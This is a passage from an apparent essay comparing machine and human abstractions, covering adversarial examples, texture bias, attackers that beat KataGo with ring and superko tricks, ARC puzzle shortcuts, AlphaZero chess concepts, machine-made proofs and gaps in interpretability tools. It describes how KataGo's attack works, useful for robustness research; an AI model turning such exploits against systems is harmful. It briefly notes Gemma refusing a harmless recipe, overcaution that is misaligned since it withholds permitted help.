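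Different networks seem to learn some of the same non-robust features, which people miss. An adversarial example made for one network often fools others, and among five architectures, those that learned most from the relabelled pictures were also the easiest to fool with examples made for another network. By contrast, networks often failed to recognise metamers made for other networks.

Later work complicates this account. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) proposes that many non-robust features respond to small parts of things people recognise, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers, so a non-robust feature need not be alien. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions how useful these features are, arguing that if they were as useful as ordinary features, a network should be able to learn good general representations from them alone. *Adversarial Samples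 Are Not Created Equal* (2026) distinguishes a class of attacks that exploit a weakness in one network's weights without adding or removing any feature of the data. Ilyas and colleagues had allowed for this possibility.

The experiment with relabelled pictures still shows that some patterns people can't see carry real information and generalise to new photographs from the same collection. These patterns stop working when someone deliberately alters the image. We can't tell from the experiment how well they would work with a different camera or in different weather, which are more common changes.

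### Texture and other shortcuts

*Shortcut learning* occurs when a network relies on a pattern that predicts the answer in its training data but not in general, as the wolf detector did. The most influential claim about shortcuts is that image classifiers recognise objects by texture, whereas people recognise them by shape. In 2019, Robert Geirhos and colleagues had people and networks classify hybrid pictures, such as a boat's outline filled with the texture of chairs. People tended to name the shape, while convolutional networks, in which each layer combines information from neighbouring patches of the image, tended to name the texture.

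Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, found several problems with this test. The "texture" in the hybrids also contained colours and bits of outline, and it filled more of the picture because it covered the background as well as the object. People answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have nudged them towards shape. A forced choice also measures which cue is more conspicuous, and a network might depend heavily on a different cue in ordinary pictures.

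Burgert and colleagues instead removed one cue at a time and measured how much accuracy remained. They disrupted shape by cutting each picture into squares and shuffling them, reduced texture with a smoothing filter, and removed colour by converting to grey. Twenty people saw the pictures for a fifth of a second each. The table gives accuracy as a percentage of the score on unaltered pictures:

| | 9 squares shuffled | 36 squares shuffled | Texture smoothed | Colour removed |
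|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5 | 76.3 | 97.9 | 99.9 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2 | 27.6 | 79.5 | 92.4 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3 | 61.8 | 86.7 | 94.8 |
| CLIP | 95.9 | 75.8 | 94.9 | 98.4 |

The performance of ResNet-50, the convolutional network with basic training, fell most when small squares destroyed the details of shape. Burgert and colleagues conclude that the network relies mainly on local shape and has no inherent bias towards texture.

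The second half of that conclusion is overstated. In the paper's own measurements, the smoothing filter left about half of the texture in place, whereas shuffling 36 squares left less than a fifth of the shape. Shuffling may have caused the larger drop because it was the harsher treatment. Comparing people and networks under the same treatment is safer, and the older network did worse than people under every treatment. Smoothing reduced its accuracy by a fifth and people's by about a fiftieth. The network did rely on texture more than people do, though probably less than the hybrid pictures suggested.

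A better training recipe raised the same network's score on the 36 squares from 27.6 to 61.8, so much of its fragility came from training rather than architecture. CLIP, which learned from captions as well as pictures, came closest to people.

The same network also relied more on colour with medical images, and more on texture with satellite and aerial photographs. Texture is a shortcut only where it can change without changing the right answer. It is a reasonable cue in photographs taken from above, because fields and housing estates differ largely in texture from that view.

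### Circular groups in Go

Go offers a cleaner test, because nobody disputes who won. Players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 × 19 points. Stones of the same colour connected along the lines form a group, and the empty points next to the group are its *liberties*. A group that loses its last liberty is removed from the board.

KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, learned mainly by playing against itself. Its network suggests moves and estimates who is ahead, and a search then explores how the game might continue. The number of *visits* measures how much KataGo searches before each move. With about 64 visits, it already plays better than any person.

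*Adversarial policies in Go*, by a team led by Tony Wang, describes a program trained to beat the Go program KataGo. The attacker won 97.3% of its games when KataGo searched with 4,096 visits per move, yet it loses to human amateurs. It lets KataGo build a ring of stones around a small group, then surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo treats the ring as safe until it is too late to save it. Amateurs can see the danger, and an expert can carry out the attack without a computer's help. The attack also worked against other leading Go programs.

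KataGo's concept of a safe group therefore matches the human one in almost every position that comes up in normal play, but differs for large rings of stones.

KataGo's developer, David Wu, hypothesizes that the cause is the network counting the same liberties more than once when a group forms a ring. In a convolutional network, each point on the board receives information only from nearby points at each layer, so a count of liberties has to travel along a group step by step. Suppose a row of stones has four liberties. A stone in the middle might receive a count of one from its left and two from its right, and add the one beside it to make four. In a ring, both directions lead to the same stones, so the same liberties can arrive from both sides or go round again. Four liberties might then count as eight or more, and a group in serious trouble would look secure.

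Wu estimates that large, vulnerable rings occur in fewer than one game in a thousand, so a network would gain little by learning a more complicated method that handles them. Breaking the ring in a test position also tends to correct KataGo's evaluation, even if the group inside remains surrounded. This fits the hypothesis well, but the evidence comes from the network's outputs, and another faulty method could produce the same mistakes.

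If the problem is that circular groups were rare in KataGo's training data, extra practice on them should help. From December 2022, Wu started a small share of KataGo's practice games, at first 0.08%, from positions with circular groups. KataGo stopped losing to the original attacker. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) then trained new attackers against the improved program and tested two defences of their own. For one, they alternated between training KataGo and training an attacker for nine rounds. For the other, they replaced the convolutional network with a transformer, in which distant points on the board can exchange information directly.

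| Defence | Attacker | Visits by the defender | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice on circular positions | New, with a larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | From the final round | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Trained separately | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Trained separately | 4,096 | 4% |
| Transformer network | Original, retrained | 65,536 | 78% |

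The defences made attacks require more compute, and the separately trained attacker almost never won against a longer search. But the 56% win rate is hard to dismiss, because it came against a May 2024 version of KataGo that had trained on circular positions for well over a year, including some from an earlier attack by Tseng and colleagues. That version was also searching about a thousand times more than it needs to beat the best human players.

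The new attacks differed in the size of the ring, its position and the shape of the stones inside it. A person would see these as minor variations on one idea. KataGo seems to have learned to handle particular kinds of ring without learning to evaluate rings in general.

One of the new attacks exploited the superko rule, which forbids repeating an earlier arrangement of the board, instead of using a ring. The attacker set up a position in which KataGo gave away two stones as if it could then take one back, but superko made the recapture illegal. This attack won 91% of games at 512 visits but worked less well against longer searches. KataGo's network receives information about which moves the rule forbids, yet according to Wu, its predictions in these positions stay the same whichever version of the rule applies. The network appears to have learned to ignore the rule in this kind of exchange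 because the rule almost never matters there.

The transformer result weakens Wu's hypothesis, at least as a full explanation. A transformer doesn't have to pass counts from neighbour to neighbour, yet this one had the same flaw. The original attacker, without retraining, won 2.5% of games against it at 512 visits. The part of the hypothesis about rare data could still be right, because a transformer could also learn a method that works only on groups without rings. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play causes the flaw. A program that plays only against copies of itself may never face an opponent that exploits a mistake they all share. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* reports that a hybrid of a transformer and a convolutional network defended more successfully against the circular attack than a purely convolutional network did, though Tseng and colleagues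 describe such a hybrid as still vulnerable.

Unlike an ordinary opponent, these attackers could consult KataGo's network as often as they liked and play huge numbers of games against it. The flaw rarely matters in normal play. In 2026 Shin Jinseo, the world's strongest professional, beat KataGo by two games to one, apparently without using circular groups. According to Go Magic's *Shin Jinseo vs KataGo* (2026), Shin received a two-stone head start and extra time because people can no longer compete with the best programs on even terms.

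KataGo has since gained a transformer network, which the analysis service AI Sensei finds significantly stronger and less likely to misread complicated fights. It may still be exploitable, as earlier versions were despite playing superbly on average. In Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo*, Wu discusses circular groups as one of the remaining weaknesses of Go programs. The evidence suggests that the flaw has become harder to exploit, but nobody has shown that it is gone.

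### Right answers from unintended rules

KataGo trained on a single game, and a system with broader training might form more robust abstractions. The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), which François Chollet introduced in 2019, tests this with puzzles. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. *The ConceptARC Benchmark* (2023) introduced a simpler set, ConceptARC, built around 16 basic concepts such as *inside and outside* or *same and different*, and reported that people did far better on it than machines.

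Two years later, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) gave 480 of these puzzles to OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*. The models received each grid as a table of digits, each standing for a colour. With a moderate amount of reasoning, o3 solved 77%, similar to the 73% solved by people who saw the grids as pictures.

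Beger and colleagues also asked for the rule behind each answer and classified the rules as intended, unintended but consistent with the examples, or wrong. In one puzzle, the intended rule was to remove the top and bottom objects. Gemini's rule was to sort the objects by size, break ties by the digit that stood for their colour, and remove the first two. This fitted every example but gave the wrong answer on the test grid. In another puzzle, the answer was the colour in the middle. Claude's rule was to find the least common digits and take the second smallest, which happened to give the right answer.

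When allowed to use programming tools, o3 and Gemini each used unintended or wrong rules for about 27% of their correct answers, compared with about 19% for Claude and 7% for people. The models' rules also referred to cells, rows and values more often than people's did, and to objects and shapes less often.

The comparison is imperfect. About 19% of people's rules for correct answers were missing or too unclear to classify, and the researchers had no rules for people's wrong answers. People might also have used the digits if they had seen them. The order of the colour codes in the table of numbers is a real pattern, and only someone who knows the codes are arbitrary would ignore it. A stated rule may also differ from the method a model used, as it did when Claude explained how it added 36 and 59. Beger and colleagues checked for this and found that over 90% of the answers they examined followed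 from the stated rule, which is reassuring but doesn't prove that the model used that rule.

A rule that depends on colour codes will fail when someone renumbers the colours. Beger and colleagues report preliminary signs that models rely too heavily on the standard numbering in the main ARC tests too.

Scores can also make a model's abstractions look worse than they are. When given pictures instead of numbers, o3 solved only 29% of the puzzles, even with tools, but it stated the intended rule for 40%. It often identified the right rule but made mistakes reading or redrawing the grid.

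A more demanding test is whether a model can apply the same rule repeatedly. *ConceptARC at Scale* (Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 1,600 newly generated puzzles, each with ten test grids. The best openly available model tested, Qwen3.5-27B, got 63% of the test grids right. It solved at least one grid in 93% of the puzzles, but all ten in only 23%.

This looks like poor generalisation, and Mondorf and colleagues interpret it that way. But a model with the same 63% chance of solving every grid would solve all ten only about 1% of the time, so this model seems to have a reliable rule for some puzzles and an unreliable one, or none, for others. A single wrong cell also counts as a failure, so some failures may be mistakes in applying a correct rule. We would need human scores on the same ten grids to know how unusual these results are.

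The number of training examples matters a great deal. Mondorf and colleagues trained a small network from scratch on the three examples that came with each puzzle, and it solved all ten grids in 2% of cases. With 24 examples per puzzle, the figure rose to 58%, higher than for any of the large models. With too few examples, several rules fit equally well, and little in the examples favoured the intended one.

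They also looked at how the models represent the puzzles. For each puzzle, they checked whether a second puzzle that shared some property was closer in the model's embedding space than one that didn't. By chance, this would happen half the time. In one of Qwen's middle layers, it happened 73% of the time for puzzles with the same operation, such as recolouring or moving an object, and 65% of the time for puzzles with the same ConceptARC concept. The model's categories differ from the ones the designers chose, but a person could easily understand them. It is unknown whether the model uses this grouping to solve puzzles, because nobody altered the representations to see what would change.

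The strongest models are now tested on a harder benchmark, ARC-AGI-3, in which the solver enters an unfamiliar, game-like environment and must discover the rules by acting. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve every environment and leading models scored under 1%. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* that by November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 79% on the standard setup. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the same setup and 100% on one adapted for OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize results that Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

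This is much better evidence of robust generality than a high score on ConceptARC, because the solver can't rely on having seen the rules before and has to find out when its guesses are wrong. An unintended rule that fits three fixed examples is less likely to keep working over a long series of actions. The gap between one model's scores of 70.3% and 100% also shows how much a score can depend on how the test is set up. We can't tell from the scores whether the models think of these environments in human terms, and Beger and colleagues' figures for o3 are too old to settle the question.

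### Is it safer to be human-like?

*Alignment with Human Representations Supports Robust Few-Shot Learning* (2023), by Ilia Sucholutsky and Thomas Griffiths, examined whether machine concepts are more robust when they are more like human ones. It compared 491 vision models on few-shot learning, which means learning a new category from a handful of examples, and found a U-shaped relationship between performance and agreement with human similarity judgements. The models that agreed most with people did well, but so did those that agreed least, and the ones in between did worst.

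Their theory had predicted this, and an analogy helps explain why. An adviser who answers 90% of yes-or-no questions wrongly is as useful as one who answers 90% correctly, because you can reverse every answer. Each gives about 0.53 bits of information per question, whereas an adviser who is right half the time gives none. Similarly, a representation that differs systematically from the human one can still be a good basis for learning human categories.

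The models that matched people most closely also performed better on unusual images and when the kind of image changed. Human-likeness therefore seems to help, although a model can learn quickly without it. This evidence is correlational, since the models differed in many other ways. Retraining vision networks on human similarity judgements was a stronger test because it compared the same networks before and after. The retraining also improved few-shot learning and performance on unfamiliar images.

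Both results come from tasks in which people defined the right answers, which gives an advantage to networks that group things as people do. That advantage might disappear in predicting how proteins fold, or in classifying land from aerial images, where texture is a useful cue. A single human-like trait is also an unreliable sign of robustness. Burgert and colleagues cite earlier work in which neither a preference for shape nor one for texture reliably predicted how well a classifier would generalise.

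People have blind spots too. Ilyas and colleagues point out that calling a feature non-robust depends on a human standard of which changes are small. A creature that could see those faint patterns might find the altered photographs obviously different and be puzzled that people still called them dogs. Veerabadran and colleagues reported in 2023 that subtle changes designed to fool networks also influence what people see. In Go, a professional would never lose a ring of stones to a beginner's trick, but misjudges so many ordinary positions that KataGo can give the professional a two-stone head start and still win a game.

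Human-likeness is therefore a poor definition of robustness. An abstraction holds up if it tracks what still determines the right answer after conditions change, and both human and non-human abstractions can fail to do that. With circular groups, the clearest human advantage is that people can correct the mistake more easily. A novice can learn to defend against the attack from a simple explanation, while KataGo trained on such positions for more than a year and still lost to an attack that used a larger ring.

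## Can people learn concepts that machines have discovered?

A novice Go player can learn to defend a ring of stones because other people understand the danger and can explain it. When only a machine has learned a concept, no person can explain it. Researchers have tried to solve this problem by having people study a machine's examples and by coining words for its concepts. The problem became urgent in mathematics in 2026, when AI systems produced major proofs faster than people could understand them.

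### Looking for chess ideas that people lack

In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) searched for chess concepts that AlphaZero had learned but people had not. Most research on the insides of networks starts from a human concept, such as king safety, and looks for it in the network, so it finds only knowledge that people and the network share. Schut and colleagues define a concept as a unit of knowledge that one player can pass to another, who can then use it. Under this definition, a new way of applying familiar ideas also counts as new knowledge.

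AlphaZero learned chess through self-play. A chess plan has to work against an opponent who resists it, so it is more likely to be worth learning than the private conventions that self-play can produce in cooperative games.

Like KataGo, AlphaZero combines a network with a search through possible continuations. For any position, the search produces a preferred line of play and several inferior ones. Schut and colleagues assume that AlphaZero prefers a line because it contains more of some concept (or less, if the concept is a danger), and that the concept is a direction in the network's activity. They look for a vector *v* such that

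*v* · *z*⁺(*t*) ≥ *v* · *z*⁻(*t*) at every step *t*

where *z*⁺(*t*) is the network's activity after *t* moves of the preferred line and *z*⁻(*t*) is its activity after *t* moves of an inferior one. Of the vectors that satisfy this, they take the one whose entries have the smallest total size, which tends to set most entries to zero. (A vector of nothing but zeros would satisfy the condition trivially, so it doesn't count.)

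Suppose the activity at each step consisted of only two numbers. Along the preferred line they are (2, 5) and then (4, 1), and along the inferior line they are (1, 3) and then (2, 6). The first number is higher in the preferred line at both steps, so *v* = (1, 0) works. The second number is higher in the preferred line at the first step but lower at the second, so *v* = (0, 1) fails. The layer that Schut and colleagues mainly used has 16,384 numbers, so many vectors would separate a single pair of lines by accident. They therefore compared the preferred line with several inferior lines that branch off at different moves.

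The researchers checked the method on strategic themes that people had labelled. Adding a theme's vector to the network's activity improved the moves it chose in puzzles on that theme, so the network seems to use at least some of these vectors.

Most of the vectors the method finds are of little interest, because they represent familiar ideas or apply to only one position. Schut and colleagues started with positions where two strong versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move, then applied two filters.

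The first filter tested whether a concept was teachable. The student was an early version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the teacher in fewer than 20% of the concept's positions. It trained on some of the concept's positions and was then tested on others. Students improved much more after training on a concept's positions than after training on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This filter removed 97.6% of the candidate concepts.

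The second filter tests for novelty. Schut and colleagues gave the network 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and the same number from human games, and found the main directions of variation in each set. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's directions reconstructed its vector more accurately than the human ones did, no matter how many directions they used. This removed 27.1% of the concepts that had passed the first filter. Of every 1,000 candidates, about 24 would pass the first filter and 17 or 18 would pass both.

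The novelty filter measures what appears in human games, which is not the same as what people know. A grandmaster might understand an idea but avoid it because it is too risky under time pressure. The teachability filter has a similar weakness, since a concept that is easy for an earlier version of the same program may be hard for a person, or the reverse.

### Four grandmasters

The human students were Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave, all of them current or former world champions in some form of chess. Each first solved four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. They then studied AlphaZero's preferred lines for those puzzles, and finally solved the same number of new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer was correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. Schut and colleagues report percentages without saying whose they are, and the counts follow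 from the number of puzzles:

| Grandmaster | Puzzles in each test | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 0 (0%) | 5 (42%) |
| 2 | 12 | 4 (33%) | 7 (58%) |
| 3 | 12 | 3 (25%) | 5 (42%) |
| 4 | 16 | 6 (38%) | 7 (44%) |

All four players improved, and together they went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24, though the fourth player solved only one more puzzle than before.

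In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop to its natural square. AlphaZero first moved it two squares further, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn, and then retreated it to the natural square. The advanced pawn weakens Black's king, which lets White sacrifice the queen several moves later. After seeing this line, the grandmaster called the move "clever" and explained what was wrong with the advanced pawn. The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles on this concept before studying AlphaZero's lines and two of four afterwards.

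Chess players have long known how to provoke pawn weaknesses, but the connection with a slow, strategic queen sacrifice seems to be new. Schut and colleagues suspect that AlphaZero differs from people mainly in which concepts it applies in which positions, because it never learned rules of thumb such as getting the king to safety early. If they are right, the grandmasters learned unusual uses of human concepts, which is easier than learning a concept with no human counterpart.

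The experiment had no control group that solved both sets of puzzles without studying AlphaZero's lines in between, so the second set might have been easier. The players might also have picked up AlphaZero's general style, such as its willingness to give up material for space, without learning the particular concepts. A comparison with random positions, like the one used for the student networks, would have helped to rule this out.

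Matching AlphaZero's move is also an imperfect measure of learning. A player can copy a move without understanding it, or understand it and still prefer another. In the second test, the grandmasters often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments but played another, which counted as wrong. Their explanations are probably better evidence of understanding than their scores.

The search covered only concepts that correspond to a single direction with few active entries, and it relied on the assumption that one concept explains each plan. Because the first filter kept only teachable concepts, the results can't show how much of AlphaZero's knowledge people could learn. They do make it plausible that the best human players can learn some of it.

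### New words for machine concepts

The grandmasters learned from examples, and nobody named the concepts. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, argue that people should coin new words for such concepts, because familiar ones can mislead. (Been Kim also worked on the chess study.) For example, researchers once found a "sentiment neuron" whose activity tracked whether a text was positive or negative, and people who read that name may assume that the neuron matches their own idea of sentiment. A new word would leave open whether it does. A useful word is specific enough to be informative and general enough to reuse, and it combines with other words, as "house" does in "houseboat".

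Hewitt and colleagues accept that a long enough description in ordinary language might serve the same purpose, but they argue that it would be too cumbersome to build on. They also acknowledge a more serious limit, which is that people can refer to a concept without understanding it.

Their method adds a new word to a language model's vocabulary and trains only that word's embedding. Each training example contains a request that uses the word, one answer that shows the concept and one that doesn't. The word comes to mean whatever separates the two kinds of answer. In one experiment, Google's Gemma scored its own answers, and the researchers trained a word for the ones it rated highly. When they asked for a tiramisu recipe that was extremely *not* this word, Gemma refused to give one and warned about hazardous ingredients. Refusals were often among its lowest-rated answers. The effect was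 small, with average scores of 3.8 out of 5 for answers that were "extremely" the word and 3.2 for those that were "extremely not".

A model can also describe what a new word means to it, but the description might be made up. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, test it by putting the description into the prompt in place of the word and seeing whether the model behaves in the same way:

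score = (result with description − ordinary result) / (result in training examples − ordinary result)

For example, Hewitt and colleagues trained a new word to mean "in a single sentence". Gemma's ordinary answers averaged 42.9 sentences, and the training examples averaged 1.2. When asked for synonyms for the new word, Gemma offered "lack". Asking for "a lack answer" cut the average to 15.8 sentences, even though the synonym had looked like a mistake. The score is (42.9 − 15.8) / (42.9 − 1.2), or 65%. The same request cut the median length of answers from a different model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, from 37 sentences to 4. The researchers call such words *machine-only synonyms*.

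Across seven concepts, the trained words closed 92% of the gap on average. Longer descriptions, which a stronger model compiled from Gemma's answers to a questionnaire, closed 83%, and the best single-word synonyms closed 39%. But for one trained word, which made Gemma overuse the word "like", the description closed only 32% of the gap.

A description with a high score has the right effect on the model but may still tell a person little. "Lack" scores fairly well but would mislead anyone who took it literally. The seven concepts were also familiar ones, such as brevity and flattery, so the researchers could recognise a good description. They came closer to a machine concept with a word for answers to which a stronger Gemini model would assign a higher probability. Gemma produced such answers 67% of the time when given the word and 28% of the time when given five examples instead. People can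 therefore ask for this quality without knowing what it consists of.

### Science without puzzles

Physicists face the same problem with higher stakes. Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Explores Whether Humans Can Understand What AI Learns* (2026) summarises an excerpt from Grace Huckins's book *The Prediction Revolution*, which *MIT Technology Review* published in November 2026. In the excerpt, Mario Krenn, who researches AI for physics at the University of Tübingen, predicts that computers will probably soon find solutions that physicists can't understand. He calls this the "dystopia of future science", because the goal of physics is to understand things from first principles. But he also thinks new tools, perhaps including AI, could break such solutions into manageable pieces.

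According to the excerpt, success in chess may not carry over to science. Science has no obvious equivalent of chess puzzles, which AlphaZero can generate and grade in any quantity. A grandmaster can also benefit from a good intuition without being able to explain it, but scientists have to explain their methods to one another.

### Proofs that nobody has digested

In mathematics, checking a result is unusually easy to separate from understanding it. Suppose someone adds the odd numbers from 1 to 99 and gets 2,500. Anyone can check the 49 additions, but checking them doesn't explain why the answer is exactly 50 × 50. A picture that starts with a single dot does explain it. Each later odd number of dots fits around two sides of the existing square and makes it one dot wider and taller, so the first 50 odd numbers fill a square with 50 dots on each side. The picture also gives the answer for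 any other number of terms.

Computers can now check very long arguments. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, a column on mathematics and AI, explains that a formal proof reduces an argument to steps so basic that a program can verify each one. In 2026 AI systems became good at writing such proofs, often in a language called Lean.

The longest example is the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns how far the number of primes up to a given size can stray from its expected value. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found the proof with the company's model Claude and released it on 20 November 2026 as about 17 million lines of Lean, with no paper in ordinary language. According to Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, independent mathematicians verified it the next day with several proof-checkers. People can check a proof this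 way without knowing how it works. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, lists what such checks cover: whether the formal statement says what mathematicians mean by the hypothesis, whether the code runs, whether it proves that statement, and whether it exploits a bug in Lean.

Much of the difficulty here is the proof's length, some of which is accidental. Alpöge first said that a written version would exceed 250,000 pages. Landymore (2026), *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that Alpöge later called that figure a joke. The real figure is about 60,000 pages, and Alpöge expects most of them to prove unnecessary. The number theorist Filippo Nuccio, cited by Torres, says that the argument draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years, so specialists may recognise many of the parts even if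 nobody can yet follow the whole. In Aaronson (2026), *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson expects mathematicians to need years to reconstruct the ideas for themselves.

People have written proofs like this too. The proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a kind of periodic table of symmetries, takes up tens of thousands of pages, and Quanta Magazine notes that nobody had fully understood it. The company Axiom Math translated it into Lean in 2026 and reported 96 errors in 47 published papers, all minor and correctable. A readable proof can also be wrong. On the day of Alpöge's announcement, a 940-page draft proof of the Riemann hypothesis also appeared, written by hand by Alessandro Masullo. Readers using AI found problems in it within hours, and *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz,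 2026) reports that Masullo himself says it is far from ready.

A proof can also be hard to learn from because its ideas are unfamiliar, and shortening it won't fix that. In October 2026 OpenAI released hundreds of mathematical results, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture implies that for many optimisation problems, even slightly beating the standard approximate solutions is intractable in general. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, read the proof the night it was released. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) quotes text messages in which Moshkovitz wrote that the proof "invents a completely new bizarre code". In this field, a code is a redundant way of writing down information, so that reading a few places can reveal whether the whole is nearly correct. Moshkovitz described the new code as "some alien craziness"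 with a recursive construction, different from the two standard codes named in the messages.

Moshkovitz also complained that the paper was horribly written, with irrelevant citations and earlier results used without explanation. It was impossible to read without AI help, and an OpenAI model had to piece together what a central component does from claims scattered through the text. Bad writing can make an ordinary idea look alien, and these were first impressions from a night when almost nobody had understood any of the new proofs. But Moshkovitz knew the existing codes well, so the judgement that this one is new carries some weight.

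A new idea in a proof is easier to learn from than one inside AlphaZero in at least one respect. The proof has to define the code exactly, in mathematical language people already use, whereas Schut and colleagues had to infer AlphaZero's concepts from its activity. Mathematicians can also ask an AI for a simpler version and have a computer check that it still proves the theorem. This helps them avoid false explanations, but a correct proof may still not help them understand the idea, and it doesn't show how the AI came up with it.

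If people could use the new code to prove something else, that would be a good sign that they understood it, much as the grandmasters had to solve new puzzles. Moshkovitz thinks there is a lot to learn from the code, but also suspects that the conjecture has another proof based on a more natural one. If so, mathematicians could understand why the conjecture is true without adopting the machine's idea.

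## What can interpretability tools miss?

Unlike a published proof, which has to define even its strangest ideas, a network's internal activity comes with no definitions, so researchers use interpretability tools to work out what it represents. Some of these tools start from concepts people already have, and most of the others end with a description in human words, so a non-human abstraction can go unnoticed at either point.

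### Searching for named concepts

A probe is a small classifier that predicts a property of an input from a network's activity. To build one for "wolf", researchers collect photographs with and without wolves and record the activity *h* that each produces in one layer. They adjust weights *w* and an offset *b* until *w* · *h* + *b* is positive for the photographs with wolves and negative for the others. If the probe works on new photographs, the layer contains information that distinguishes the pictures people label "wolf".

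A probe is trained on examples that someone has labeled, so it can only test for a concept that a person already has. It can also seem to find a human concept where the network has a different one. For example, a wolf probe would do well on the wolf detector that relies on snow, because snow predicts the label.

Barez and colleagues describe several checks on probes. One is to train the same kind of probe on random labels. If it does almost as well on those, its success with the real labels says little about the network. Another is to erase the probe's direction from the activity and see whether the network's behaviour changes:

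*h*′ = *h* − [(*h* · *w*) / (*w* · *w*)] *w*

For example, erasing the direction *w* = (1, 0) from *h* = (3, 4) gives *h*′ = (0, 4). A change in behaviour suggests that the network was using the erased information, although the erasure can also damage other concepts.

Neither check would expose the snow detector. Erasing the snow direction would make the network worse at recognising wolves, which would seem to confirm that the probe had found the network's concept of a wolf. Only photographs of wolves without snow, or snow without wolves, would reveal the mistake. If the network relied on something that people have no concept of, nobody would know which photographs to take.

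### How a sparse autoencoder works

Sparse autoencoders let researchers search without choosing the concepts in advance. An autoencoder of this kind is a separate network that learns to reconstruct the activity of one layer. It computes a score for each feature in its dictionary, which usually has several times more entries than the layer has numbers, and sets negative scores to zero. It then multiplies each feature's direction by its score and adds up the results to get a reconstruction, *x̂*, of the original activity, *x*. Training adjusts the whole process to minimise

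loss = |*x* − *x̂*|² + λ × (sum of the scores)

The first term penalises reconstruction errors. The second, weighted by λ, encourages the autoencoder to use few features at a time. Some versions drop the second term and keep only the *k* highest scores for each input.

Suppose that a layer has only two numbers, and that its activity for the word *short* is (3, 4.1). The dictionary has three features:

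| Feature | Direction |
|---|---|
| Starts with *s* | (1, 0) |
| Concerns size | (0, 1) |
| The word *short* | (0.6, 0.8) |

The features for *s* and for size can reproduce the activity exactly, with scores of 3 and 4.1. The feature for *short*, with a score of 5, gives (3, 4) instead of (3, 4.1). If λ is 0.2, the loss is 0.2 × 7.1 = 1.42 for the two features and 0.01 + 0.2 × 5 = 1.01 for the single feature, so training favours the single feature. The feature for *s* then does not activate on a word that starts with *s*, and the reconstruction leaves out a little of the activity.

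To interpret a feature, researchers look at the inputs that activate it most strongly and describe what those inputs have in common, or ask a language model to do so.

*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) points out that human theory enters well before this last step. Anyone who uses a sparse autoencoder assumes that concepts are rarely active and lie along straight directions. Some versions also assume that a feature is unimportant when it is only weakly active. A concept that does not fit these assumptions, such as the circle on which some language models arrange the days of the week, would be split into several features, none of which represents the whole circle.

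### What the dictionary leaves out

An unfamiliar abstraction could be in the part of the activity that the dictionary fails to reconstruct. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of how much can be lost. It compares how well different methods pick out ten kinds of object from an image model's embeddings of photographs, using the F1 score, which is 1 if a method selects every example of a category and nothing else. A simple classifier that used the full embeddings scored 0.998, while the best combinations of autoencoder features scored 0.90 for one type of autoencoder and 0.75 for another. The comparison favors the classifier, which was scored on the same photographs it learned from, but the gap is large.

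The features in the dictionary can also mislead. In *absorption*, a general feature fails to activate because a more specific one activates instead, as in the example of *short*. In *splitting*, one feature in a small dictionary becomes several in a larger one. A feature for the word *bank* might split usefully into investment banks and river banks, or into fragments that mean little.

Zhang and colleagues studied both problems in Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google, by looking for features that represent a token's first letter. These results, averaged over the alphabet, come from four autoencoders trained on the same layer:

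| Features in dictionary | Active per token | Tokens on which only a narrower feature fires | Letters that the main feature mostly covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 4,000 | 40 | 2% | 1.0 |
| About 65,000 | 40 | 35% | 0.3 |
| About 65,000 | 160 | 4% | 1.0 |
| About 65,000 | 640 | 0% | 8.9 |

Someone who used only the second autoencoder might conclude that the model has a patchy concept of each letter, and someone who used only the last might conclude that it lumps about nine letters together. The language model is the same in every row, so a claim about its concepts means little without the dictionary's size and the number of active features.

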